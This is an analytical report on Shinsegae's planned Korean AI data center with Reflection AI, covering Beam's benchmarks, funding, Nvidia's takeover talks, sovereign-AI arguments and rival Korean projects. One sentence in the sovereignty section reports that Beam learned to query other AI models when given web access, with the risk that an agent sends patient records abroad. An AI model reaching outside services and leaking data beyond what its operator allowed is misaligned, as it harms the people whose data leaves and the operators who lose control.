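Beam's license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone run the model, change it and sell services based on it without paying Reflection AI. Meta released its own open-weight model a day earlier, but companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it. A Shinsegae cloud service would not need such an agreement for Beam, but neither would Naver or any other Korean competitor, so Beam gives the joint venture no exclusive product. Reflection AI could still sell the venture its engineers' help, custom versions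 of the model and perhaps its access to Nvidia's chips.

### How Beam compares

In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam scored fairly close to the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, it scored 80.1, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also matched GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, on advanced reasoning while using a third to a quarter of the computing, though Reflection AI called this comparison approximate. But GLM-5.2 dates from June, and Z.ai had released a newer model, GLM-5.3, in August, according to a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

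The independent testing company Artificial Analysis found a much larger gap. The table gives the company's mid-November 2026 scores from its *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
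| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI, US | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |

Part of the difference comes from the tests, since Artificial Analysis uses newer ones, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot had also replaced Kimi K3 by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far bigger than Beam and costs more to run. DeepSeek's model is a fairer comparison because it is about Beam's size, and it scores nearly twice as high while using fewer parameters per token. Antonoglou argued that Beam compares well with it on efficiency, but Reflection AI left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores and token use.

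However, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Beam among the models that need the least time per task. Beam may therefore suit high-volume work, such as answering shoppers' questions, better than difficult engineering.

Shinsegae could also find stronger models elsewhere in the United States. Chung's venture capital firm has invested in both Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which made Inkling. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

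Beam's current rank matters less to the Korean project than whether Reflection AI can keep improving its models, because a new center is unlikely to open before 2029. By then Beam 1.0 will be at least two years old. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a report in The Information that Reflection AI plans a larger model for early 2027. Reflection AI is far behind the leading open-weight developers, and FutureSearch estimates a 5 percent chance that it will lead Artificial Analysis' open-weight ranking at any point before 2028.

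### The Korean-language model

American press reports in March described plans for a model specialized in Korean, but by early December Reflection AI had not announced a Korean version of Beam. The scores above barely measure how well Beam handles Korean, because they come from an index made up mainly of English tests. Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

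Adapting Beam would be much easier than building a Korean model from scratch. Engineers would train it further on Korean text, then fine-tune it on Korean questions and answers. Reflection AI has published fine-tuning recipes and tools that measure how such changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026).

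Training Beam further on Korean text would take little computing. If the engineers used 100 billion tokens, equal to about 0.4 percent of Beam's original training data, the 6,144-GPU cluster would process them in about three hours at the speed of the original training, and a single 72-GPU rack in about ten days. The engineers would spend much longer collecting good text, getting permission to use it and checking that the model handles Korean law, honorifics and product names correctly.

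Beam's main advantage could also be smaller in Korean. A model trained mostly on English tends to split Korean words into more tokens, so the same answer may cost more in Korean. Shinsegae could measure this now by running the published weights on a sample of E-mart's customer messages.

### Funding and computing contracts

The funding talks reported in March led to a round of about $2.5 billion, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. Turing Post (2026) lists JPMorgan as the reported lead investor. Accounts differ on when the round closed, but Laskin confirmed the valuation in April. By FutureSearch's count, Reflection AI has raised about $4.6 billion in total.

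Reflection AI's largest known expense is computing. In June it agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 systems at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis for $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion in total. The whole $2.5 billion funding round would cover less than 17 months of that rent. In July the cloud company Nebius agreed to sell it another $1 billion of capacity, according to *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026).

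After the first three months, either side can end the $6.3 billion SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, Turing Post reported. Reflection AI could therefore avoid paying the full amount, but SpaceX could also take back the machines the startup uses to train its models.

Revenue is unlikely to cover these costs soon. FutureSearch's median forecast is annualized sales of $35 million by the end of 2027, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. FutureSearch counts the Korean center among several possible sources of income that are based on memoranda with no published price. Reflection AI will therefore almost certainly need more money from investors before the center opens.

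Racks for the full 250 MW Korean data center would cost roughly $4 billion at the prices estimated earlier, nearly as much as Reflection AI has raised in total. The company could perhaps help buy the GPUs for a small first phase. For the full center, its promise to provide chips more plausibly means that it would arrange an order that others pay for.

### Experience with large data centers

Reflection AI has shown that it can keep thousands of GPUs working together. Its cluster had 71 errors during training, and the median recovery took eight minutes, according to *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026). A single faulty chip can halt a whole training run, so this experience is useful for the engineering work the company promised Shinsegae.

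Reflection AI was a tenant in Memphis, where SpaceX supplied the building, power and cooling. The 10,500 GPUs in the final training stage would draw about 20 MW, less than a tenth of what the partners plan in South Korea. The developers there would also have to arrange the electricity and build the cooling.

Interruptions also matter more when serving customers than when training a model. Engineers restart a stopped training run from a saved copy and lose some time, but a bank's customers notice at once when its AI service stops. Reflection AI's own online service for Beam was still in a free public test in the autumn, and other companies, including CoreWeave and Together AI, also host the model. Shinsegae I&C has kept customers' servers running for two decades, so the joint venture may need the company more than the partners' announcements suggest.

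Reflection AI has grown from about 60 employees in autumn 2025 to about 230, by FutureSearch's count. They are working on the next model, a security-testing tool called Laser, agreements with US government agencies and the Korean plans. In an interview that Turing Post published eight days before the Shinsegae signing, Antonoglou said the company was concentrating on building models and "applications will follow", but the April plan for E-mart's shops consists almost entirely of applications.

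### Nvidia's talks with Reflection AI

On October 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection AI or buy it. It said the companies might reach a deal within weeks, but the talks could still end without one. Nvidia had already invested $800 million. Reflection AI declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026).

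Besides a purchase or a larger stake, the newspaper described an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection AI's staff and license its technology without buying the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or an offer of computing power, and said the two sides had not agreed on terms. A takeover is therefore less well supported than further investment.

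In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq, reportedly for $20 billion, and hired Groq's chief executive and other senior staff. In September 2026, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about $12.9 billion.

Eight weeks after the Financial Times report, neither company had announced a deal. Turing Post wrote in November that no deal had been completed. On November 30, Mark (2026) still described the talks as early-stage in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, but that blog post relied on the October reports, so it is weak evidence that the talks were continuing.

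### What a deal would mean for Shinsegae

| Outcome | Shinsegae's partner | Chips for Korea | Regulatory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests more | Reflection AI | Probably easier to get | Probably light for a small stake |
| Nvidia hires the team | Reflection AI, without much of its staff | Uncertain | Perhaps none at first, with a risk of investigation |
| Nvidia buys the company | A subsidiary of Nvidia | The partner's parent makes them | Probably months |
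| No deal | Reflection AI, still in need of money | No change | None |

More investment by Nvidia in Reflection AI would suit Shinsegae best. Reflection AI would have money to train its next models, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to want the Korean project to succeed. The joint venture would still need its own purchase contract.

An acqui-hire would be the most awkward outcome, because Reflection AI would remain the company that signed the memorandum, but the people who were to build its models and install its servers might work for Nvidia. Groq kept its cloud business after its own deal, so Reflection AI might also keep its customer projects, but Shinsegae would still need to know who would train the Korean model and support the center for the next ten years.

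This kind of deal can also avoid a long antitrust review, at least at first. Constantin, citing The New York Times, wrote that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid one. A similar deal for Reflection AI could draw the same scrutiny and prolong the uncertainty for Shinsegae.

If Nvidia bought Reflection AI outright, Shinsegae would have a far richer partner that makes the chips itself, but that partner might be less committed. Some of Nvidia's larger Korean customers, such as Naver and SK, sell computing that would compete with Shinsegae's. Nvidia could keep the Korean project, shrink it to a supply contract or drop it. Competition authorities in the United States would probably examine the purchase, and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission might too. Reflection AI could be reluctant to take on large new commitments in the meantime.

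A change-of-control clause in the joint venture contract would let Shinsegae renegotiate or leave if someone bought Reflection AI. An acqui-hire might not change the company's ownership, so to cover one, the contract would also have to name key engineers or guarantee a certain level of service. The partners aim to set up the venture by the end of December, so Shinsegae may have to negotiate these terms before it knows what Nvidia will do. Signing without these terms would harm Shinsegae more than missing the deadline by a few months.

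### The case for open weights as sovereign AI

Laskin argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." With Beam's weights on Korean machines, a ministry can keep its documents in the country. Its engineers can test the model, fine-tune it on Korean law and keep an old version for as long as they like. The Apache license is perpetual, so Reflection AI, or Nvidia as its new owner, could not withdraw the right to use the version already published.

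A bank could get this kind of control without a 250-MW data center by running Beam on a server in its own building. Beam's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, and a single server with eight recent Nvidia GPUs has several times that much memory. The joint venture would be selling convenience and scale to customers that do not want to buy and maintain such servers.

Data can still leave the country even if the model's weights stay there. During training, Beam learned to query other AI models when it had web access, according to Constantin's article on its launch. An agent that did this in a hospital might send patient records abroad, so the operator would have to restrict its internet access.

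### What would still come from the United States

If Washington or Reflection AI cut off the Korean center in 2031, Beam and the installed GPUs would keep working. But the operator could not get new chips to replace failed ones or Nvidia's latest software, and within a few years the equipment would be slow and costly compared with its competitors'. The partners would have given South Korea useful time to find another supplier, but would not have made it independent.

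Reflection AI has no published obligation to keep releasing weights for future models, and its policy could change under a new owner or if it needs more revenue. FutureSearch reported that in August the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release. The exemption makes new versions easier to publish, but a later administration could reverse it.

The center's operator may matter as much as its location. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the proper legal order can require companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. If Reflection AI's staff ran the machines and could read customers' data, keeping the servers in South Korea would not prevent this. A Korean operator that held the encryption keys would protect the data much better. The partners have not settled who will operate the center,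 so nobody can yet judge this part of their promise.

Engineers can test how Beam behaves, but Reflection AI has not released its complete training data, so Koreans cannot fully check what the model learned from or repeat its training themselves. A public consortium in Switzerland went further, training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

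Open weights also don't give South Korea a reason to choose an American model, because a Korean operator could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's model and have the same physical control over a stronger system. Many government agencies would distrust a Chinese model, and hidden flaws are hard to rule out in any set of weights. If so, the argument for Beam depends on trust in its developer and on South Korea's alliance with the United States.

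In March, Turing Post questioned whether demand for sovereignty could sustain Reflection AI, since government contracts are slow and irregular. It expected most of the money to go first to infrastructure and cloud services rather than to model suppliers. If that is right, Shinsegae's half of the project has better prospects than Reflection AI's, provided that Shinsegae can pay for it.

### Korean models as an alternative

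The South Korean government is also funding domestic AI models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five Korean teams to develop them, with public support including GPUs and data. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including Naver's, which it judged insufficiently independent because the image-processing component of its model used weights from China's Alibaba.

By that standard Beam could not qualify as a Korean model, even after training on Korean text. This could limit the joint venture's sales to the government, the customer that cares most about sovereignty. Private companies might choose whichever model works best at an acceptable price.

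Korean developers have the advantages of knowing the language and local market and answering to Korean courts. SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, is slightly larger than Beam, so size alone does not set Beam apart. But the Korean teams also train mainly on Nvidia's chips. Korean startups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips for running models, but replacing Nvidia's chips throughout a 250-MW center would be a very different project from the one Shinsegae announced.

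Shinsegae could offer more than one model, because the same GPUs can run Beam, A.X K1 and other open-weight models. This would appeal to more customers and make its cloud service less dependent on Reflection AI's progress. Reflection AI might resist this if its share of the income depended on customers choosing its models.

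## Data centers of other Korean conglomerates, 2025 to November 2026

By the end of November 2026, companies were building at least four other large AI data centers in South Korea, and a smaller one had opened in Seoul. GS Group, an energy and retail conglomerate, announced its project three months after Shinsegae signed with Reflection AI, and it broke ground while Shinsegae was still looking for a site.

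### SK and Amazon in Ulsan

SK Group's project was among the earliest. The group makes memory chips, sells energy and runs the country's biggest mobile network, SK Telecom. SK Telecom is building a data center in the southeastern port of Ulsan with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The June 2025 plan was for about 100 MW on 36,000 square meters in the Mipo industrial complex, according to IEEE ComSoc. AWS brings its existing cloud and AI services, along with customers who already pay for them.

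SK appears to have chosen the site for its power supply. A nearby SK Gas plant burns liquefied natural gas to produce electricity and heat. The fuel arrives at about minus 160 degrees Celsius and must warm up before it can burn, so the data center could use some of that cold for cooling.

*SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK expects to start operating the 7-trillion-won center in the second half of 2027. Probably only part of it will open then, since the 2025 schedule had 40 MW ready in November 2027 and the full 100 MW in February 2029. Builders were still working on the site when President Lee Jae Myung toured it on November 21, 2026.

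SK Telecom said in July that it would expand the site to 1 GW, but accounts of its progress conflict. On September 11, SK chairman Chey Tae-won told reporters that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". According to The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026), this meant nearly 900 MW was already under construction. 김 (2026), in *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"*, described it as a planned addition of 900 MW that Chey hoped to announce soon. The second reading is more likely, because adding 900 MW to the original 100 MW would make 1 GW.

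SK also signed several preliminary agreements at a summit in San Francisco on July 24. It plans up to 2 GW of AI data centers in South Korea with Nvidia, opening in stages from 2027. It plans another center of about 1 GW with the American AI developer Anthropic, according to *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026). SK Telecom plans up to 15 GW across the country in the long term, and BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (2026) puts SK's data center plans at about 1,000 trillion won. The capacity figures probably overlap, and only the first 100 MW in Ulsan is clearly under construction.

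### OpenAI's plans with Samsung and SK

In October 2025, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom joined Stargate, OpenAI's program to build very large data centers. Korean officials then described two centers, one with Samsung and one with SK, starting at about 20 MW. Eleven months later, the companies had not announced the start of construction. The head of OpenAI's Korean office said on September 9, 2026 that the project was taking much longer than expected because the data centers OpenAI now needs differ from those it had in mind the previous October. 안 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"* that the companies were still in talks.

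Like Shinsegae's project, this one is based on memorandums of understanding. Samsung, SK and OpenAI had still not agreed on a design after nearly a year, although they have far more money and technical staff than Shinsegae and Reflection AI. Shinsegae's partners could also struggle to agree on a design, because a building they design in 2027 may have to house chips that Nvidia has not yet announced.

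OpenAI was also negotiating with several Korean infrastructure companies over "inference residency", its term for processing requests to its models on machines inside South Korea. A bank could then use OpenAI's models without sending customer records abroad. The bank would not control the model, as it could if it used Beam's open weights, but many buyers may care more about where their data goes. OpenAI's plan would therefore make Shinsegae's service harder to sell. It might also have made OpenAI a tenant of Shinsegae if the group had not suspended their talks in April.

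### Hyosung's center in Seoul

Hyosung, an industrial group that makes heavy electrical equipment, opened a 30-MW data center in the Geumcheon district of Seoul on June 16, 2026. A joint venture between Hyosung Heavy Industries and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC), a Singaporean data center operator, owns it. According to *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul* (Lee, 2026), Hyosung supplies transformers, switches and power management systems, and STT GDC provides design and operating expertise. The partners designed the data center for cloud and AI companies but named no tenants when it opened, and they did not publish a price or a source of electricity. They consider its location one of its main advantages because large power connections in Seoul have become hard to get.

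Of all these projects, Hyosung's is organized most like Shinsegae's. Hyosung had no data center business of this kind and formed a joint venture with a foreign specialist, STT GDC. Hyosung's chairman met STT GDC's chief executive in 2019, the companies became partners in 2021, and five years later they opened a center about one-eighth the planned size of Shinsegae's. Hyosung had an easier start in some ways, because STT GDC already ran data centers in several countries, whereas Reflection AI has only rented computers in other companies' buildings.

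### The national projects of June 2026

On June 29, 2026, the president announced three "mega-projects" for semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI", or AI that controls machines such as robots and cars. The projects would cost a total of 1,558 trillion won and aim to turn three provincial regions into centers of advanced industry, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an article on the government's website.

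The first stage of the data center project is to provide 8.4 GW by 2029, all outside the Seoul area, with 5 GW from SK, 2.4 GW from GS and 1 GW from Naver. The companies are to spend about 550 trillion won, which they must supply themselves or raise from investors, according to 박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*. Their shares add up to the full 8.4 GW, so Shinsegae's center is not part of this stage, but it could count toward the government's later goal of 18.4 GW by 2035.

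The government has several reasons for wanting so many data centers. They use large numbers of Korean memory chips, and the president called them "key infrastructure behind physical AI" during his visit to Ulsan, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). Building them in the provinces would also spread investment beyond Seoul. The government also wants to develop the industries that supply data centers, including cloud services, Korean AI chips, and power and cooling equipment, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동…인프라 생태계 전방위 육성*. It hopes these investments will lead to new exports. That could cause friction with the United States, which is scrutinizing South Korea's support for exporters, Korea Pro reported.

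Government help so far consists mostly of easier rules and faster decisions. The president also promised to help with a shortage of construction workers. On November 20 the science ministry published draft rules that would exempt data centers of up to 50 MW outside the Seoul area from the grid impact assessment, according to Voltgrid News. This could help Shinsegae a great deal, because a first phase of up to 50 MW outside the Seoul area could skip the assessment if the ministry judges each phase separately instead of counting the whole 250 MW. Shinsegae would still need KEPCO to agree to supply the electricity.

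### Naver's expansion in Sejong

Naver runs South Korea's most popular search engine and a cloud business, and develops its own AI models. In June 2026 it announced a 55 MW AI center at its existing data center in Sejong, in central South Korea. A month later, at the San Francisco summit, it raised the target to 200 MW by 2028 and said it intended to reach 1 GW eventually.

The July plan depends heavily on outside money. Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver, and the investment firm Brookfield would fund up to $9 billion of the project, with Naver paying the rest. Together, these sums could total $10 billion, more than Naver's 2025 sales of about $8.2 billion. As of July, however, Brookfield's offer was not binding, and Nvidia would invest only if Naver secured at least $9 billion in firm commitments from others, according to Nvidia.

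Naver's plan shows that international investors will at least consider a Korean AI data center almost as large as Shinsegae's. However, Naver could offer them a working site and an existing cloud business, while Shinsegae would have to persuade investors before it had a comparable site or a record of running GPUs.

Naver is also seeking many of the same customers as Shinsegae. It plans to rent the Sejong machines to Korean companies, industries and government agencies, as well as to AI developers in both countries, and like Shinsegae it calls them "sovereign" infrastructure. Its claim to independence has weakened, though, because it is changing its HyperCLOVA X models to build on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. A customer choosing between Naver and Shinsegae may therefore be choosing between two adapted American models, both running on Nvidia's chips. Naver has the advantage of long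 experience with Korean text and its own data.

The July announcement does not identify the power source for the expansion.

### Samsung's centers and its investment in Helix

Samsung SDS leads two Korean projects, including the state-backed National AI Computing Center, which is due to open with 40 MW in 2028. The science ministry held the groundbreaking on August 3, 2026 in Haenam, a rural county in the southwest, according to 钛媒体's *由三星SDS牵头的韩国国家人工智能算力中心正式开工*. Samsung SDS and its partners, which include Naver's cloud company, the telecom company KT and the internet company Kakao, won the project in a public tender.

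Shinsegae has named government agencies among its future customers, but the Haenam center will give the government its own machines to use and to offer to Korean AI developers. Agencies could still need more computing than the center's 40 MW can provide, but several of the companies they would naturally ask first are already in the Haenam group.

The other project is Samsung SDS's own center in Gumi. The company began building the initial 60 MW in early November 2026. Samsung SDS will rent out some of its GPUs there and let other customers install theirs, Nam reported. Other Samsung companies will also use the center, particularly to train the AI that controls robots in their factories. The published investment of 427.3 billion won is only about 7 billion won per megawatt, so it almost certainly excludes the cost of most of the chips. Samsung SDS has not said where the electricity will come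 from.

The Gumi project is a useful model for Shinsegae because Samsung SDS does not have to buy every GPU in the building. Customers that install their own machines also take the risk that the machines lose value. Hosting those machines brings in less revenue per megawatt than selling AI services, but a first phase that combined the two would cost Shinsegae far less than one filled with its own chips.

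Samsung is also investing in data centers abroad. On September 29, six Samsung companies said they would invest $1 billion in Helix Digital Infrastructure, a US company that the investment firm KKR founded to build data centers together with their power plants, transmission lines and fiber networks. Samsung Electronics is to pay half. Nvidia, the US power company Vistra and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund are also founding investors, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성전자 등 삼성 6개사, 美 AI 인프라기업 '헬릭스'에 10억불 투자*. Adam Selipsky, a former chief executive of AWS, runs Helix.

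The investment adds no capacity in South Korea, but it could help Samsung sell equipment to Helix. Samsung Electronics bought the German cooling company FläktGroup in 2025, and Samsung SDI makes the backup batteries that keep servers running during a power failure. Samsung C&T builds data centers and power plants. A week after the Helix announcement, Shinsegae committed the same amount, $1 billion, to the takeover of Warner Bros.

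### GS in Donghae

The largest project under construction is GS Group's data center campus in Donghae, where the president attended the groundbreaking on November 28, 2026. The full campus would have a capacity of 2.4 GW, and the presidential office said it would "become Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", according to The Korea Herald's *Lee attends groundbreaking ceremony for major AI data center in Gangwon* (2026).

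GS plans a first phase of 1.2 GW, with 700 MW on about 264,000 square meters of an industrial complex and 500 MW on land nearby. According to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026), the first building, with 100 MW of capacity, should be finished in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the phase by 2029. The second 1.2 GW is due in 2030.

GS expects the buildings and their equipment, excluding computers, to cost 15 trillion won for the first phase and 30 trillion won for both phases. GPUs and memory could bring the total to 120 trillion won. At these rates, a 250-MW center would cost about 3.1 trillion won without computers and 12.5 trillion won with them. This supports Hankyung's estimate of more than 10 trillion won for Shinsegae's project, if that estimate includes the chips.

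GS had a site from the start, which allowed it to move quickly. It set up a special company, GS AI Infrastructure, on June 11 and signed an agreement with the city and province in July. The grid assessment took less than three months, and the city issued a building permit for the first 100 MW in October. GS also met with residents and, after they commented on the plan, rerouted an underground power line around a traditional market. Shinsegae cannot hold such meetings or apply for a permit until it chooses a site.

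By late November, GS had not named a tenant, GPU supplier, financing partner or source of electricity for its data center. Its large coal-fired power station in Donghae is an obvious candidate to supply the power, and the underground line will connect the data center to a local substation. But Voltgrid News found no published arrangement for delivering either the first 100 MW in 2028 or 1.2 GW a year later. It also noted that GS AI Infrastructure does not specify whether its figures refer to grid supply or power for computers, the same ambiguity as in Shinsegae's 250 MW figure.

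GS estimates that building the first phase will take about 70,000 workers in total, but operating it will employ only about 1,000 people, directly and indirectly. At that ratio, Shinsegae's full center would support roughly 200 jobs. That is few for a site of its size, and a mayor comparing it with a factory might reasonably ask for more. GS will also likely be hiring electricians and pipefitters for later phases when Shinsegae would need them for its first.

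### The claim to be the largest

Shinsegae's claim in March to have the largest AI data center in South Korea, built or planned, was defensible only with narrow definitions of an AI data center and of a plan. The strongest evidence against it at the time was Naver's plan to expand its Sejong site to 270 MW. But that figure is for the whole campus, which Naver built to store data and run its search engine and other online services. The 55-MW AI center there came only in June. Counting only buildings designed mainly for AI, Shinsegae's 250 MW was larger than anything Naver had announced by March, and larger than the first 100 MW in Ulsan. However, SK had already spoken of expanding Ulsan to 1 GW, and it is hard to see why that ambition should not count as a plan if Shinsegae's project did, since Shinsegae had no site.

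Shinsegae's project is no longer the largest AI data center planned in South Korea. The first phase of GS's campus in Donghae is nearly five times the size of Shinsegae's entire project, and the full campus is almost ten times the size. Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea* called it the country's first gigawatt-scale AI data center to enter construction. SK Telecom's 1-GW plan for Ulsan is four times as large as Shinsegae's. Naver's 200 MW planned for 2028 is smaller than Shinsegae's project, but Naver also intends to reach 1 GW.

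The buildings that the other groups have started are much smaller than these totals. Shinsegae's finished 250-MW center would be larger than the first 100 MW in Ulsan and the first 100 MW in Donghae combined. But Shinsegae also plans to build in phases, so the fair comparison is with its first building, whose size it has not announced.

### What each group brings

SK and GS have an advantage in electricity, which is often the hardest thing for a data center to obtain. SK Gas runs a power plant near the Ulsan site. GS has decades of experience building and running power plants, and the city it chose for its data center has one. Hyosung makes transformers, which other developers have to wait for. Shinsegae has no energy company, so it would depend on KEPCO or on contracts with other generators. It also has to buy all its electrical equipment at market prices.

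SK and Samsung make memory chips, which the computers in all of these centers need. Owning a chipmaker gives SK a second way to profit, because each new data center increases demand for memory. It also gives SK regular contact with Nvidia, while Shinsegae has to rely on Reflection AI for that contact. It does not give SK free chips, however, since SK hynix could sell the same memory to someone else at full price.

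SK Telecom, Samsung SDS and Naver have much more experience running data centers than Shinsegae, whose IT company has run ordinary data centers since 2004 but none as large as the planned one. SK Telecom's AI business earned 156 billion won in the first quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of it from data centers. Samsung SDS has been building and operating data centers for 30 years. GS's experience is closer to Shinsegae's, and it has signed agreements with companies that provide some of what it lacks, including the telecom company LG Uplus and the electrical equipment maker LS Electric. Shinsegae could sign similar agreements.

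Other conglomerates also have land and demand for computing, which are supposed to be Shinsegae's special contributions. GS has a construction company and a site, and its GS25 convenience store chain, one of the country's biggest, could use the same kinds of ordering and pricing software as E-mart. Samsung's factories would probably use more computing than either retailer's shops. But Reflection AI could use E-mart's very broad range of products and customers to develop retail software, which might also sell to other shops. This could earn Shinsegae money without a 250-MW data center.

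Reflection AI's model is more distinctive, since neither GS nor Hyosung has announced a model of its own. It is less of an advantage over Naver and SK Telecom, which both have large models that already work in Korean. GS and Hyosung may not need a model if they only rent space and power to companies that bring their own.

### Will enough customers come?

South Korea would need far more customers for AI computing than it has today to fill the planned centers. Under the assumptions used for Shinsegae's center, 8.4 GW would power roughly two to three million GPUs, around ten times the 260,000 the country had secured. That capacity is also about two and a half times the official forecast of peak power demand from all South Korean data centers in 2030.

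The data centers would also need a very large income. If computers account for three-quarters of the 550 trillion won, as in GS's estimate, they would cost about 410 trillion won. Recovering that over five years would take 82 trillion won a year, nearly three times E-mart's annual revenue, not counting electricity, staff or interest. Korean companies and agencies are unlikely to spend that much on rented computing by 2029, so most of the money would have to come from foreign AI companies that use machines in South Korea to serve users elsewhere.

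Some evidence suggests that such companies are interested. Amazon is a partner in Ulsan, and Anthropic has signed its preliminary agreement with SK. Demand is also strong near Seoul, where KT's cloud company took all 60 MW of a center in Ansan, according to Voltgrid News. The government points to forecasts that the world will invest $5.5 trillion in AI data centers by 2030 and believes South Korea can win a share. But foreign companies can choose among many countries, and GS has started building without announcing any tenants.

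Chey, who plans to build more of this capacity than anyone else, said at the forum in Ulsan in September that he was worried about making "huge investments" without "much return". He warned that a bubble could form if AI does not earn enough. He argued that the industry has to find better business models and pay for further investment from its own revenue, but he did not propose building less.

Staffing could be another obstacle. *'Race against time'* (Park, 2026) points out that many skilled workers do not want to leave Seoul and that suppliers are scattered around the country. This applies more to chip factories than to data centers, which need few people once they open, but the mega-projects include both and will compete for engineers.

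Shinsegae's position depends on how much of this capacity the other groups build, and when. If they meet their 2029 targets but do not attract foreign customers, they will probably offer spare GPUs to Korean companies at low prices, just as Shinsegae is trying to fill its first phase. Shinsegae could not easily match those prices, because E-mart has less money to cover losses. If the larger projects are late, computing in South Korea may stay scarce, and Shinsegae's modest first phase could find customers more easily, provided it is not delayed even longer. Such delays are likely, given the slow progress of OpenAI's plans and the gap between GS's first 100 MW and its 2029 target.

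### The projects side by side

The table shows each project as it stood in the latest reports up to the end of November 2026. "Not given" means neither the companies' announcements nor the press reports on them include the information.

| Owner and partners | Site | Size | Cost | Power source | Customers | Opening | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and AWS | Ulsan | 100 MW, with 1 GW planned | About 7 trillion won | SK Gas plant nearby | AWS's cloud customers | 40 MW in late 2027, the rest in 2029 | Under construction |
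| OpenAI with Samsung and SK | Not settled | About 20 MW each at first, as described in 2025 | Not given | Not given | OpenAI | Not given | Still in talks in September |
| Hyosung and STT GDC | Seoul | 30 MW | Not given | Not given | Cloud and AI companies, none named | June 2026 | Open |
| Naver with Nvidia and Brookfield | Sejong | 55 MW, rising to 200 MW | At least $10 billion | Not given | AI developers, companies, government | 200 MW by 2028 | Existing site; expansion funding not final in July |
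| Samsung SDS and partners, National AI Computing Center | Haenam | 40 MW at first | 2.5 trillion won | Not given | Government and Korean AI developers | 2028 | Under construction |
| Samsung SDS | Gumi | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | 427.3 billion won, probably without most chips | Not given | Samsung companies and others | End of 2028 | Under construction |
| GS | Donghae | 1.2 GW, then 2.4 GW | 30 trillion won, or up to 120 trillion with computers | Not given | None named | First 100 MW in 2028 | First 100 MW under construction |
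| Shinsegae and Reflection AI | Not announced | 250 MW | Over 10 trillion won, by industry estimates | Not given | Shinsegae's shops; no others named | Not given | Memorandum signed; joint venture not announced |

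## Samsung, SK hynix and the memory chips in AI servers

Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, sell about two-thirds of the world's working memory by revenue. Both could earn money from Shinsegae's AI data center, but only indirectly. Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and places it in the same package as its GPUs, so the chips would reach Shinsegae inside Nvidia's racks. There is no publicly known deal for either company to supply the project directly.

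### Why a GPU needs fast memory

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the parameters needed for that token from memory. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so the GPU often spends most of its time waiting for data.

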